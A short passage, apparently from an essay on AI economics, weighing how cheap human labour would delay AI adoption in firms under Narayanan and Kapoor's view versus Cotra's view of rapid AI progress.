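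Cheap labour matters more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because each year of delay in ordinary firms then delays the main effects of AI. But even then, the delay from cheap labour would matter less than its length suggests, because it overlaps with other delays. A company that needs three years to reorganise its claims department is not delayed further if AI costs more than its clerks for the first two. Cheap labour adds to the total delay only where price is the last obstacle, which is most likely for simple, separate tasks such as answering routine queries.

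If Cotra is right, cheap labour would hardly affect how fast AI improves. It would mainly affect how widely firms had deployed AI by the time far more capable systems arrived. Many call centres and back offices might still employ people, and firms could then replace those workers with systems much better than the ones that were too expensive a year or two earlier.
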